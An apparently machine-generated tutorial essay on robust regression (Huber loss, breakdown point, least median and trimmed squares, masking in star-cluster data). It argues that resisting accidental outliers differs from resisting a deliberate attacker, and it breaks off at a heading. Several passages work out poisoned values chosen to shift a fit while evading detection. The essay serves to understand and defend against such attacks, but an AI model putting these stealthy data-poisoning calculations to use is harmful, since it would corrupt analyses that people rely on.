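# Robust Regression and Security Against Attackers: Why Resisting Outliers Is Not the Same as Resisting an Adversary

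## Outliers, robust fits and attackers: the ideas needed

Robust regression methods fit a line, or its equivalent in more dimensions, to data so that a few bad data points do not ruin the fit. Fox and Weisberg (2018), in *Robust Regression in R*, date most of these methods to between the mid-1960s and the mid-1980s. Their inventors were thinking of accidental errors, such as a misread dial or a misplaced decimal point. People who defend computer systems face a problem that looks similar, except that somebody corrupts the data on purpose.

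An outlier is a data point that happens to lie far from the pattern of the majority. In an attack, somebody chooses which data points to change, and by how much, in order to do harm. A value of 119 where 11.9 belongs may be a typing error or a fraud, and the fit is the same either way, but the two justify different assumptions about the next bad value. Typing errors are accidental, so they seldom fall exactly where they would do the most damage, whereas an attacker who can work out where that is will put the data there every time.

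### A line through six points

The simplest regression uses a straight line to predict one quantity, the response, from another, the predictor. The residual of a data point is its observed response minus the response that a given line predicts. Least squares, the standard fit, picks the line with the smallest sum of squared residuals. For example, if the predictor takes the values 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and the responses are 2.1, 3.9, 6.2, 7.8, 10.1 and 11.9, the least squares line has a slope of 1.98 and an intercept of 0.08, and no residual is larger than 0.19 in absolute value.

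Suppose the last response is now recorded as 119 instead of 11.9. The slope jumps to 17.28 and the intercept drops to −35.62. The spoiled data point has a residual of 51.0, but the fifth data point, which is correct, has a residual of −40.7, so anyone looking for the error by the size of the residuals would have two suspects. Several outliers together can hide one another completely, as *Short course on robust statistics* (2025) points out. The most common formal rule for rejecting suspicious values can barely detect a single distant outlier among ten observations, as Hampel (2001) notes in *Robust statistics*.

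The formula for the slope explains the jump. With x for predictors, y for responses and x̄ for the mean predictor, least squares gives

slope = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)yᵢ / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

The slope formula therefore multiplies each response by a fixed number, which grows with the distance of its predictor from the mean. For the last data point this multiplier is 2.5/17.5, or one seventh, so adding seven to that response raises the slope by one, and adding seven million raises it by a million. Unlike a careless typist, an attacker can use this to choose the slope. Writing −1.94 in the last row makes the line flat, and writing 19.06 makes the slope exactly 3.

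### Huber's loss, and what a leverage point does to it

In 1964 the statistician Peter Huber, in *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, proposed to minimise something other than the sum of squares. An M-estimator is a fit that replaces the squared residual by another loss, ρ(r), and minimises the sum of those losses. Huber's own choice was

ρ(r) = r²/2 if |r| ≤ k, and ρ(r) = k|r| − k²/2 if |r| > k

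For residuals smaller than the threshold k, this is least squares. Past the threshold, the loss grows in proportion to the residual instead of its square, so an outlier has much less influence on the fit. A smaller k makes the fit more resistant to outliers but less precise when the data are clean. Fox and Weisberg give the usual compromise, k = 1.345σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the errors. If the errors follow the normal (bell-shaped) distribution, the fit is then 95 per cent efficient, meaning it needs about 100 data points to reach the precision that least squares reaches with 95.

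With k set to 1 throughout, Huber's fit to the six clean data points is the same as the least-squares fit, because no residual comes near the threshold. When the value in the last row is changed to 119, the slope is 2.29, a little too steep but recognisably the same line. The slope is still 2.29 when that value is 1,190 or a million, because a data point beyond the threshold has the same influence on the fit however far away it lies.

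Because that pull is constant, an attacker who may alter only the last response can move the slope only between 1.69 and 2.29, whereas with least squares they could produce any slope at all. Huber's fit is a real defence here, whether the wrong number is malicious or accidental. But the attacker does not need 119 to reach the upper end, because 14.1 has the same effect. The altered point then lies only 1.0 above the line, while one of the unaltered points lies 0.7 below it, so the attack is much harder to notice than the slip.

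The defence also depends on which number the attacker can change. If the last response is restored to 11.9 but a misplaced decimal point changes the predictor from 6 to 60, the data point becomes a leverage point, which means its predictor value is extreme enough that it can pull the fit strongly.

| Data | Least-squares slope | Huber slope (k = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1.98 | 1.98 |
| Last response 119 instead of 11.9 | 17.28 | 2.29 |
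| Last predictor 60 instead of 6 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

Huber's loss does not help in the last row. The line passes so close to the bad data point that the point's residual shrinks to −0.11, as small as any of the six, so a loss that discounts large residuals does not discount it. Hampel advises checking leverage points separately in any case, because a correct one may be the most informative observation in the set. Other robust fits, such as least median of squares and least trimmed squares, handle bad leverage points by basing the fit on roughly the best-fitting half of the data.

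### Two measures of robustness

Frank Hampel's doctoral thesis of 1968 supplied the two measures that statisticians still use to compare such fits. The influence function is the effect on an estimate of adding a vanishingly small share of data at one chosen point. Write T(F) for the estimate computed from a distribution F, and Δₓ for a distribution that puts all its weight on the value x. Then

IF(x) = limit, as t → 0, of [T((1 − t)F + tΔₓ) − T(F)] / t

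The influence function of the mean is x minus the mean, which grows without limit as x moves away from the mean. For the median, the influence function has the same size wherever x lies, and only its sign depends on which side of the median x is on. An M-estimator's influence function is proportional to the slope of its loss, and the slope of Huber's loss levels off at k.

*Short course on robust statistics* shows that the influence function in regression has two factors, one that depends on the added data point's residual and one that depends on its position among the predictors. Huber's loss bounds the residual factor but lets the position factor grow without limit. The last row of the table is an example of this failure.

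Hampel's other measure, the breakdown point, concerns large damage. It is the smallest share of the data that must be replaced by arbitrary values to push an estimate beyond all bounds. Davies and Gather, in *The Breakdown Point*, credit the version for finite samples to Donoho and Huber in the early 1980s. *Breakdown and Groups* writes it, in slightly different symbols, as

breakdown point = (1/n) × the smallest m for which sup |T(altered sample) − T(sample)| = ∞

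where n is the sample size and "sup" means the largest value over every possible way of altering up to m data points. Some authors quote the largest share that an estimate can survive instead, which for a finite sample makes a difference of one data point.

A small medical data set illustrates the measure. In 1905 Cushny and Peebles compared how much two sleeping drugs prolonged the sleep of ten patients, and textbooks used the figures for decades as an example of normally distributed data. The ten differences, from largest to smallest, are 4.6, 2.4, 1.8, 1.4, 1.3, 1.3, 1.2, 1.0, 0.8 and 0.0. Hampel (1973), in *Robust Estimation*, reanalysed them and found a mean of 1.58, a median of 1.30, and a mean of 1.24 without the 4.6. That one patient accounts for most of the gap between the mean and every robust estimate Hampel tried. If someone had recorded the 4.6 as 460, the mean would be 47.1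 and the median would still be 1.30.

A single value can thus move the mean by any amount, so the mean's breakdown point is 1/n, which statisticians round to 0 for large samples. The median's is 1/2, and no sensible estimate of a central value does better, because beyond one half the bad data outnumber the good. Least squares also has a breakdown point of 1/n, and so does Huber's fit if the bad data point can have an extreme predictor as well as an extreme response.

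### What robust statistics was for

Hampel listed three reasons in 1973 why real data depart from the textbook model. People round and group their measurements. They make gross errors, such as copying mistakes, wrong decimal points or measuring a member of the wrong population. And the model was often only an approximation to begin with. Hampel estimated that 5 to 10 per cent of the values in a typical data set are wrong. A spot check of records at one clinic had found 8 to 12 per cent wrong, and a study of seismograph readings had found 5 per cent certainly wrong and another 2 per cent suspect. Morgenthaler (2007), in *A survey of robust statistics*, traces the concern back to the beginnings of experimental science. Neither Hampel's reasons nor Morgenthaler's examples, such as a catalyst used at too high a concentration, involve anyone trying to mislead the analyst.

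Robust statistics began with John Tukey's observation in 1960 that tiny departures from the normal distribution can spoil methods that are optimal under it. Tukey mixed normal data with a small share of values drawn from a normal distribution three times as wide, which made extreme values somewhat more common. When these values made up 10 per cent of the data, the mean's efficiency fell to about 70 per cent. A share of just 0.18 per cent was enough to make the standard deviation a worse measure of spread than the average absolute deviation. Tukey focused on such mild cases because he thought analysts would notice gross non-normality anyway, so the practical danger lay in departures they could barely detect (quoted in Huber, 2002, *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics*).

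Huber's paper of 1964 turned the mixture into a general model. In Huber's contamination model the data come from

F = (1 − ε)F₀ + εH

where F₀ is the distribution the analyst believes in, H is any other distribution whatever, and ε is the contamination fraction, the share of the data that is assumed to be corrupted. Each observation is good with probability 1 − ε and may be anything at all with probability ε.

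Huber already took a pessimistic view of H, judging each estimate by its variance under the worst H. He proved that Huber's loss, with k matched to ε, minimizes this worst-case variance among M-estimators. The setup resembles a game in which the statistician chooses an estimate and an opponent, having seen the choice, picks the errors. However, the main theorem requires H to be symmetric, a restriction an attacker is unlikely to respect. Under symmetry, bad values fall equally on both sides, so they make the estimate more variable without biasing it.

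If H may be asymmetric, the median minimises the largest shift that contamination can cause. When F₀ is a standard normal distribution, *Short course on robust statistics* gives the median's largest possible shift in very large samples as Φ⁻¹(1/(2(1 − ε))), where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the normal curve. With 10 per cent contamination (ε = 0.1), the shift is at most 0.14 standard deviations, whatever H is.

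### Where the dispute begins

Robust statistics was developed to deal with innocent mistakes, but its mathematics already applied to deliberate corruption as well. The breakdown point is the clearest example. Its definition allows values in the actual sample to be replaced with arbitrary ones and takes the worst result over every possible replacement, with no condition on why the values are wrong. If fewer than half of the values are bad, the median stays within the range of the good ones, even if a saboteur who has studied the whole sample chose the bad ones.

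This is the argument that robust statistics already covers attackers, and much later work has taken it up directly. *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (2024) describes even Huber's model in terms of an adversary who may add bad data but not remove good data. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2019) adds that this adversary is oblivious, meaning they act without seeing the good data. Theorists now usually assume a stronger attacker, who sees the clean sample before choosing what to replace. *Finite-sample properties of the trimmed mean* (2025) calls this model, known as strong contamination, standard in recent high-dimensional work.

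The case against is that an estimate can move a long way without moving "beyond all bounds". If we replace the four smallest of the ten sleep differences with enormous numbers, we are still below the breakdown point, so the median does not run off to infinity. But it moves from 1.3 to 3.5, more than two and a half times its original value. A researcher worried about stray decimal points can accept that, since four slips out of ten, all in the most damaging places and in the same direction, would be extraordinary bad luck. Somebody who wants one drug to look much better than the other would make those same changes deliberately.

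The two camps can agree on every theorem and still disagree about security, because they differ over whether an infinite error is the main danger. That depends on who is corrupting the data, and so does the amount of protection needed. Huber thought that insisting uncritically on a breakdown point near 50 per cent was as foolish as uncritically using a method with one below 5 per cent. That seems right for accidental errors, given how often they occur in practice. But an attacker corrupts as much of the data as they can reach, and the rate of accidental errors doesn't predict how much that will be.

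### Five questions about an attacker

For regression and other structured problems, Hampel wanted more than a single number, and asked "which outliers can cause what damage?" Security researchers answer this kind of question with a threat model, a description of what an attacker wants, knows and can change, and at what stage. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sorts attacks by similar criteria. It excludes failures without an adversary, so it begins about where Hampel's 1973 list stops. Five questions are enough to describe the threat to a fitted line.

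An attacker may want to make the fit useless, shift it slightly in a profitable direction, or make the model get one particular prediction wrong. These goals call for different changes to the data, and a method can block one without blocking the others.

An attack's success depends partly on what the attacker knows. To choose 14.1 for the last row of the six-point example, an attacker must know the other five data points, the fitting method and k. An attacker who knows none of this might write 119, which would gain them nothing and reveal the attack.

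Breakdown points and contamination fractions both measure a share of changed data points. The share an attacker can change depends on their access, such as how many accounts or instruments they control.

The damage attackers can do depends on how far they can move each data point and whether they can alter predictors, responses or both. A form that rejects responses above 20 blocks the response of 119 but accepts the one of 14.1. Huber's fit withstood a false response but not a false predictor.

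An attacker can corrupt the data used to fit a model, which is called poisoning. An attacker can also leave those data alone and alter an input the model receives once it is in use. The altered input is a crafted input, often called an adversarial example.

Putting the same questions to the two classical notions shows which attacker each of them describes.

| | Breakdown point | Huber's contamination model |
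|---|---|---|
| Goal | An error beyond all bounds | None stated; the analyst prepares for the worst H |
| Knowledge | The whole sample and the method | The method and F₀, but not the sample |
| Number of data points | The quantity to find | A share of about ε, which chance selects |
| Distance | Unlimited | Unlimited |
| Stage | Before the fit | Before the fit |

The breakdown point rests on worst-case assumptions about what an attacker knows and how far they can move data points, and most real attackers would not justify such pessimism. But it covers only one narrow goal, making the estimate arbitrarily wrong. An attacker with all the powers in that column may only want to change the slope from 1.98 to 2.29.

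The last row shows a different kind of limit, because both notions concern the data used to fit the line. Suppose the six data points are clean and the fitted line is correct, with a slope of 1.98. If someone whose true predictor value is 4 reports 5, the predicted response rises by 1.98. No choice of loss could have prevented this, because the line is already correct.

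## Four giant stars: a case where robust regression succeeds

In the six-point example, Huber's loss failed when a single predictor was wrong. Methods that resist bad predictors arrived in the 1980s, and a standard demonstration of them uses the star cluster CYG OB1. The regression predicts the logarithm of a star's light intensity from the logarithm of its surface temperature, using data on 47 stars. R Documentation's *Hertzsprung-Russell Diagram Data of Star Cluster CYG OB1* places 43 of them on the main sequence, a steep band in which hotter stars tend to be brighter. The other four are giants with surface temperatures of about 3,000 kelvin, against a cluster median of about 26,000, yet they are about as bright as the brightest main-sequence stars, or brighter.

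Rousseeuw and Hubert (2017), in *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics*, point out that the giants are correct observations of a different population. They are outliers only if the line is meant to describe the main sequence. They are also bad leverage points, because they do not follow the pattern of the majority. Star 14 is a good leverage point. It is cool for a main-sequence star but lies near the line the others follow, so it makes the fit more precise.

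### Masking

The least-squares line, as the software example *LMS and LTS with Substantial Leverage Points* reports it, is

log intensity = 6.79 − 0.41 × log temperature

This has the wrong sign, since it implies that hotter stars are dimmer. Without the four giants, least squares gives a slope of 2.05.

The residuals do not reveal the problem. The two largest belong to stars 17 and 14, main-sequence stars that lie about 1.1 below the line. The giants lie 0.4 to 0.9 above it. Deleting the four stars with the largest residuals would remove one giant and three main-sequence stars. A common rule flags residuals larger than 2.5 standard deviations, but no star here reaches even two.

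Statisticians call this masking. Several outliers pull the fit so far towards themselves that none of them stands out. Hubert, Rousseeuw and Van Aelst (2008), in *High-Breakdown Robust Multivariate Methods*, warn that masking also defeats the popular check of leaving out one data point at a time. If we delete the brightest giant, the slope only rises from −0.41 to −0.17, because the other three still hold the line down at the hot end and up at the cool end. Also deleting the second, third and fourth giants raises it to 0.16, 0.70 and 2.05 in turn. The last deletion has by far the largest effect, but testing each star on its own would never reveal it.

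### Why an M-estimator does not help

An M-estimator of the slope and intercept solves a set of equations, which SAS's *The ROBUSTREG Procedure*, a software manual, writes as

Σ ψ(rᵢ/σ) xᵢⱼ = 0, with one equation for each coefficient j

Here ψ is the slope of the loss, rᵢ is the residual of data point i, and xᵢⱼ is that point's value on predictor j. Each data point contributes a product of the same two factors as in the influence function. *Statistical consistency and asymptotic normality for high-dimensional robust M-estimators* (Loh, 2015) explains that Huber's loss bounds ψ but not x.

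The bound on ψ has little effect on the fit to the stars. With the usual threshold of 1.345σ, and σ estimated from the median absolute residual, Huber's loss starts to discount residuals at about 0.95. All four giants have smaller residuals than that, so they keep their full weight. Huber's loss reduces the influence of only stars 17 and 14, and the slope goes from −0.41 to −0.43, slightly further in the wrong direction.

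Minimising the sum of absolute residuals, an older robust method, fails too. Giloni, Simonoff and Sengupta (2005), in *Robust Weighted LAD Regression*, found that its line passes through one of the giants. They also calculated that, if only responses can be wrong, it takes five bad stars out of 47 to break the method down. There are only four giants, and when they raised the giants' log intensities by 10, the line hardly moved. The method therefore misses the main sequence even though it has not reached its breakdown point for bad responses.

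One of the two ways to repair the product is to shrink the second factor by giving extreme predictors less weight. Giloni and colleagues obtained a good line for the stars this way. However, Rousseeuw (1984) notes in *Least Median of Squares Regression* that the breakdown point of such weighted fits was at most 1/(p + 1), where p is the number of coefficients. That is a third for a simple line and less than a tenth with ten coefficients. Rousseeuw simulated 30 good data points with a true slope of 1 and added a cluster of 20 bad ones. Huber's fit and two weighted versions all nearly coincided with least squares, which had a slope of −0.47.

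The other repair is a loss that stops growing altogether, such as Tukey's biweight:

ρ(r) = (c²/6) × [1 − (1 − r²/c²)³] if |r| ≤ c, and ρ(r) = c²/6 if |r| > c

Beyond c the loss is flat, so ψ is zero and a point with a residual that large drops out of the equations, whatever its predictor value. *The Influence Function of Penalized Regression Estimators* (2015) concludes that, among the fits it studies, only those with a bounded loss resist leverage points. But a bounded loss can have several local minima. The giants have small residuals from the least-squares line, so a search that starts there may never move away from it. The search needs a good starting point, which Rousseeuw's methods provide.

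### Fitting the majority

Earlier robust fits had replaced the square in "least sum of squares" by something else. Rousseeuw kept the square and replaced the sum. Least median of squares (LMS) chooses the line that minimises

median of r₁², r₂², …, rₙ²

and least trimmed squares (LTS) chooses the line that minimises

r²₍₁₎ + r²₍₂₎ + … + r²₍ₕ₎

where r²₍₁₎ is the smallest squared residual, r²₍₂₎ the next smallest, and so on. The number h is usually between half and three quarters of n. Neither criterion depends on how badly the line fits the remaining data points.

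With one predictor, LMS finds the narrowest strip, measured vertically, that covers just over half of the data. For the stars it gives

log intensity = −12.63 + 3.97 × log temperature

and 25 of the 47 stars lie within 0.26 of this line. A strip around the least-squares line would have to extend 0.49 on either side to cover as many. The giants are now between 4.5 and 5.1 above the line, more than twelve times the estimated spread of the errors, so masking is no longer a problem. LTS with h = 25 gives a slope of 4.24.

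Rousseeuw proved that the breakdown point of LMS is ([n/2] − p + 2)/n, where the square brackets mean rounding down. For 47 stars and two coefficients, this is 23/47, or 49 per cent. LMS resists the four giants because any strip that covers 25 stars contains at least 21 main-sequence stars, wherever the giants are. A nearly vertical line can't keep 21 of those in a narrow strip, so the giants can't make the slope arbitrarily large.

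No formula gives the LMS line, so a program has to search for it. In *A New Algorithm for Resistant Regression*, Leroy and Rousseeuw draw a line through just enough data points to determine it and compute the median squared residual. They repeat this for many such subsets and keep the line with the smallest median. For each slope, the program can also improve the intercept by subtracting slope times predictor from every response and taking the midpoint of the shortest interval that holds just over half of the results. If the results were 21, 23, 25, 26, 26 and 299, that interval would run from 23 to 26, with a midpoint of 24.5, whereas the mean would be 70. The 47 stars form 1,081 pairs, few enough to try them all, and the best slope comes from stars 2 and 29.

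### The concentration step

A faster method for LTS improves each trial line before comparing it with the others. The concentration step, which Hubert and colleagues set out, starts from any line, keeps the h data points with the smallest residuals, and fits a new line to those by least squares. The program then repeats the step with the new line. (TRIM, a defence against poisoned data, uses the same loop.)

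If H is the set of points that the old line selects, and H′ the set that the new line selects, then

Σ over H′ of r²(new) ≤ Σ over H of r²(new) ≤ Σ over H of r²(old)

The right-hand inequality holds because least squares finds the line with the smallest sum of squared residuals over H. The left-hand one holds because H′ contains the h points with the smallest squared residuals from the new line. The LTS criterion therefore never rises, and since there are only finitely many sets of h points, the process must stop.

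It need not stop at the best line. The stars show this if we start from the least-squares line with h = 25.

| Line | Slope | Sum of the 25 smallest squared residuals | Giants among those 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | −0.41 | 2.20 | 1 |
| After one step | −0.44 | 1.82 | 2 |
| After two steps | −0.60 | 1.18 | 3 |
| After three steps | −0.68 | 1.04 | 3 |

A fourth step selects the same 25 stars, so the search ends there. The criterion has fallen by more than half, but the slope has moved further from the truth and the set of trusted stars includes two more giants. From the line with slope 4.24, the search stops after one step, at a slope of 4.22 and a sum of 0.84. Since 0.84 is less than 1.04, a program that tries both starting points will choose correctly.

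This is why practical programs start from many small random subsets. About five in six pairs of stars contain no giant, so a handful of random pairs will almost certainly include a clean one. But the breakdown point applies only to the true minimum, so a program that stops at a local minimum can return a line such as the one with slope −0.68, even when the data contain far fewer bad points than LTS can tolerate.

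### What the protection costs

The number of random subsets the search must try grows exponentially with the number of predictors, p, because a subset of p data points is free of outliers with probability of about (1 − ε)ᵖ, where ε is the share of outliers. Christidis and Salibián-Barrera (2026), in *Fast Robust Regression via Orthogonal Block Updates*, calculate that with 200 predictors and 15 per cent outliers, a 99 per cent chance of finding one clean subset takes about 6 × 10¹⁴ attempts. Their algorithm handles the predictors in blocks of about ten and needs 693 attempts. Very small blocks would take even less computation, but could miss outliers that are only visible in several predictors at once.

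LMS is also imprecise. Its error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/3) rather than the usual 1/√n, so halving the error takes eight times as much data instead of four. Its efficiency relative to least squares therefore approaches zero as the sample grows. LMS estimates can also jump when the data change slightly, as they do with the engine-knock data. LTS converges at the usual rate. Hubert and colleagues generally set h at about 0.75n, which makes LTS more precise but lowers its breakdown point to 25 per cent.

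A simple remedy is to use the robust fit only to identify outliers, and then apply least squares to the rest. This removes the four giants and stars 7 and 9, and gives a slope of 3.05.

MM-estimators, which Yohai (1987), in *High Breakdown-Point and High Efficiency Robust Estimates for Regression*, introduced, are a more refined version of the same idea. They have a breakdown point of one half and are also highly efficient when the errors are normal. In the usual version, which Christidis and Salibián-Barrera describe, the program first looks for the line whose residuals have the smallest robust scale s, where s solves

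(1/n) Σ ρ₀(rᵢ/s) = δ

The loss ρ₀ is bounded, like Tukey's. If its maximum is 1 and δ is one half, the outliers would have to make up at least half of the data to push s to infinity on their own. The program then fixes the scale at this smallest value, σ̂, and starting from the line it has found, minimises

(1/n) Σ ρ₁(rᵢ/σ̂)

where ρ₁ is another bounded loss that never exceeds ρ₀. Because ρ₁ rises more slowly, it treats more of the ordinary residuals much as least squares would, which is where the efficiency comes from. The protection survives because the average of ρ₁ starts at δ or less and can only fall. The final line must therefore still fit a large part of the data closely, on a scale that the outliers did not inflate.

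An estimator can have a high breakdown point and high efficiency and still be substantially biased. Giloni and colleagues simulated samples of 40 observations with two predictors, in which at most a fifth of the data were outliers. Their weighted fit has a lower breakdown point than the MM-estimator they compared it with, but it did much better, especially when the outliers were at leverage points, mainly because it had less bias.

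### Few, distant and accidental

The robust fits of the star data agree on the sign of the slope but not on its size. *Statistical Inference for Gaussian Kernel Robust Regression with the gkrreg Package* (2026) reports a slope of 0.97 for a recent method, compared with 3.05 for the reweighted fit, 3.97 for LMS and 4.24 for LTS. Much of the uncertainty comes from star 7, which Rousseeuw and Hubert class as intermediate between the giants and the main sequence. After the giants are removed, removing star 7 raises the least-squares slope from 2.05 to 2.80. The giants are so far from the other stars that any method able to detect them will reject them, but whether star 7 belongs in the fit is a matter of judgement.

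So the success depends on how far the giants are from the other stars, as well as on how few they are. If the giants had the same temperatures but a log intensity of 5.2, close to the cluster's median of 5.1, they would be nearer to the other stars than they really are. But an almost horizontal line would then pass very close to all four of them and fairly close to 21 main-sequence stars, with a sum of squared residuals of about 0.75. The correct line has a sum of 0.84, so LTS would choose the almost horizontal line, and the slope would fall from 4.2 to almost zero. LMS would keep its slope of 3.97, because the horizontal strip would have to be wider. Four bad stars out of 47 are far below the breakdown point of LTS, but the theorem still holds because the error in the slope is finite.

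The real giants' positions in the data result from how stars age, which has nothing to do with how anyone fits a line. An attacker who wanted to hide the link between temperature and brightness, and who knew the analyst would use LTS, could have worked out the figure of 5.2 in advance.

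## Engine-knock data: small changes that move a robust fit

LMS would survive the four altered stars that defeat LTS, but an attacker may be able to shift its fit with a much smaller change. In *A Cautionary Note on the Method of Least Median Squares*, Hettmansperger and Sheather (1992) reported that slight changes to points near the center of the data, which nobody would consider outliers, can greatly change the LMS fit. Their example was a textbook data set on engine knock, the uncontrolled burning of fuel in a petrol engine. Statisticians had generally believed that LMS was highly resistant to changes in the data.

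This happens because the LMS criterion depends only on the half of the data that a line fits best. Suppose two lines each fit a different half of the data about equally well. A slight change to some of the values can then change which line fits its half better, and the LMS estimate jumps from one line to the other.

### Ten points and two lines

*Computing the exact value of the least median of squares estimate* (Stromberg, 1991) gives a ten-point example small enough to check by hand. Each predictor value has two responses, and the line must pass through the origin, so only its slope has to be estimated.

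| Predictor | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower response | 0.3302 | 0.6590 | 0.9888 | 1.3194 | 1.6495 |
| Upper response | 0.6596 | 1.3192 | 1.9815 | 2.6289 | 3.3011 |

The lower points lie close to a line with slope 0.33 and the upper points close to one with slope 0.66. To get the highest possible breakdown point, Stromberg defines the median of ten squared residuals as the sixth smallest. The line therefore has to fit one whole group and one point from the other. The extra point is easiest to fit at a predictor value of 1, where the groups are closest together.

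That leaves two candidates. A slope of 0.385 covers the lower group and the first upper point with residuals of at most 0.27475. A slope of 0.605 covers the upper group and the first lower point with residuals of at most 0.27502. The LMS slope is therefore 0.385. But if the first upper response is 0.6600 instead of 0.6596, the largest residual for 0.385 rises to 0.27508, the other is unchanged, and the LMS slope jumps to 0.605. Changing one response by less than 0.1% raises the slope by more than half. The least-squares slope stays at 0.495, changing by less than 0.000004.

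Zuo and Zuo (2022), in *Least sum of squares of trimmed residuals regression*, point out that the 1992 article documented this instability for LMS but not for LTS. The LTS fit can also jump. In Stromberg's example, minimising the sum of the six smallest squared residuals gives a slope of 0.653. Lowering the first upper response from 0.6596 to 0.6590 reduces the slope to 0.336.

Stromberg also found a jump in real data, from a 1975 cloud-seeding experiment in Florida. The regression predicts the logarithm of rainfall on 24 days from six variables, including whether the clouds were seeded that day. When Stromberg raised the response for one day from 0.8961 to 1.1061, the pattern of LMS residuals hardly changed. Raising it by another 0.01, or 1 per cent more rain, changed which days the exact LMS fit identified as outliers.

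The most widely used LMS program gave almost the same answer before and after that last step, but this does not show robustness, because the program, which searches using random subsets, had not found the LMS fit even on the original data. Its median squared residual there was 0.060, while the true minimum was 0.024. Its coefficients imply that seeding doubles the rainfall, while the exact fit implies that seeding triples it.

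### Why a majority fit has to jump somewhere

The 1992 article drew a published comment, to which Hettmansperger and Sheather replied in 1993. Rousseeuw then defended high-breakdown fits in general in *Unconventional features of positive-breakdown estimators* (1994). Rousseeuw traced several of their odd features to the exact fit property, which means that if enough of the data lie exactly on one line, the fit is that line, wherever the other points are. In Rousseeuw's view, this property is an advantage because it helps these methods reveal hidden structure.

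A method that always follows a bare majority must also be unstable, as a small example shows. Suppose five data points lie on the line y = x and five on y = −x, with predictors from 1 to 5 on each line. An eleventh point has a predictor of 0.001. If its response is 0.001, six of the eleven points lie exactly on y = x, so the fitted slope must be 1. Changing that response to −0.001 puts six points on y = −x instead, so the slope must be −1. The closer the eleventh point is to where the lines cross, the smaller the change needed to flip the slope. LMS can't be modified to remove this jump without losing the property that Rousseeuw values.

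Rousseeuw's defence is persuasive for exploratory data analysis. Stromberg's ten points do form two groups, and the least-squares slope of 0.495, though stable, describes neither. An analyst who sees the LMS line jump learns something about the data. But if a system passes on the slope without anyone looking at the plot, that benefit is lost, and anyone who can slightly change one value can choose which group's slope the system reports.

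An attacker can cause a jump more easily when the strips around two competing lines have nearly the same half-width. If no response moves by more than δ, the half-width of the strip required around any given line changes by at most δ. For the star data, the half-widths are 0.26 for the LMS line and 0.49 for the least-squares line, so shifts of less than about 0.11 cannot make LMS choose the least-squares line, even if the attacker shifts all 47 stars. In the ten-point example, the gap between the half-widths is 0.0003.

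### Least absolute deviations

The same problem affects least absolute deviations, the older method that minimises the sum of absolute residuals. Ellis (1998), in *Instability of least squares, least absolute deviation and least median of squares*, defines a singularity as a data set where arbitrarily small changes can substantially alter the fit. Least squares also has singularities. With one predictor, they are the data sets in which every predictor value is the same, which makes the denominator of the slope formula zero. Ellis proved that the singularities of least absolute deviations and of LMS form sets with at least as many dimensions as those of least squares, and often many more. He concluded that this cast doubt on both methods as tools for exploring data.

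Stromberg's ten points happen to be a singularity of least absolute deviations. For a line through the origin, the sum of absolute residuals is

Σ|yᵢ − bxᵢ| = Σ xᵢ × |yᵢ/xᵢ − b|

so the best slope b is a weighted median of the ratios yᵢ/xᵢ, in which each ratio has a weight of xᵢ. The predictors of each group add up to 15. The weights therefore balance exactly, and every slope between 0.330 and 0.657 is equally good. If the last upper point has a predictor of 4.999 instead of 5, the lower group outweighs the upper one and the slope is 0.330. At 5.001 it is 0.657. The same change alters the least-squares slope by 0.00003.

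Real data can come close to a singularity. *Singularity of Data Analytic Operations* (Ellis, 2013) shows least-absolute-deviations lines for two data sets from a brain-imaging group in New York. Ellis moved selected observations by 1/20,000 of the interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the data). Both lines moved far out of proportion to the change, although in one case the movement was probably too small to matter in practice.

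Ellis treats such data sets as rare. The chance of landing exactly on a singularity is practically zero, and the chance of landing near one, though positive, is usually small. This is reassuring about random noise, but an attacker who can see the data can deliberately move it toward a singularity if one is within reach of the changes they can make.

### Small shifts to every data point

*On the Adversarial Robustness of Robust Estimators*, by Lai and Bayraktar, studies an attacker who has access to the whole database and can alter every value in it, but only slightly. The breakdown point instead assumes that only a limited number of data points can change, but by any amount. The tiny changes that mislead image classifiers at prediction time partly motivated the study, but its attacker changes the data used for the estimate.

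Let x₁, …, x_N be the sample and Δ₁, …, Δ_N the changes. The attacker sees the sample and may choose any changes that satisfy

(1/N) Σ |Δₙ|ᵖ ≤ ηᵖ

where η is the budget. With p = 1 it limits the average size of the changes, and with p = 2 it limits their root mean square, which penalises large individual changes more. As p approaches 0, the limit becomes one on the number of altered data points, as in classical robust statistics. The adversarial influence function (AIF) of an estimate T is the rate at which such an attacker can move it:

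AIF = limit, as η → 0, of [largest possible |T(x + Δ) − T(x)|] / η

For an estimate of a central value, the AIF cannot be less than 1, because an attacker who adds η to every value raises any sensible estimate of the centre by η. The mean has an AIF of 1. It moves by the average of the changes, so it never moves by more than η, whatever the budget, and no sensible estimate of the centre has a better worst case against this attacker.

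To find the AIF of other estimates, let cₙ be the rate at which the estimate moves when data point n moves. Small changes then move the estimate by Σ cₙΔₙ. Under a squared budget (p = 2), the attacker does best by making each change proportional to cₙ, which gives

AIF = √(N × Σ cₙ²)

For the mean, every cₙ is 1/N and the result is 1. For Huber's estimator with threshold b, let β be the share of the data within b of the estimate, where the loss is quadratic. Those data points each have a rate of 1/(βN), and the others have a rate of zero because their pull is already constant. The formula gives

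AIF = 1/√β

The attacker leaves the outer data points alone and moves each inner one by η/√β. With normal data and the usual threshold of 1.345 standard deviations, β is 0.82 and the AIF is 1.10. An attacker who can alter every data point slightly can therefore move Huber's estimator 10 per cent further than they could move the mean.

Lai and Bayraktar get a similar result for the trimmed mean, which drops a fixed share of values at each end and averages the rest. Its AIF under a squared budget is 1 divided by the square root of the share it keeps. For the ten sleep differences, dropping the largest and smallest gives an AIF of √(10/8), or 1.12. The median averages only the two middle values, both 1.3, which are a fifth of the data, so its AIF is √5, or 2.24. With a budget of 0.04 hours, an attacker can move the median from 1.30 to 1.39 by raising only those two values, by 0.089 each. The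 same budget can raise the mean only from 1.58 to 1.62. The rate of 2.24 applies until the middle values reach 1.4, the next value up, after which the attacker has to raise a third patient's value as well.

### The median against the mean

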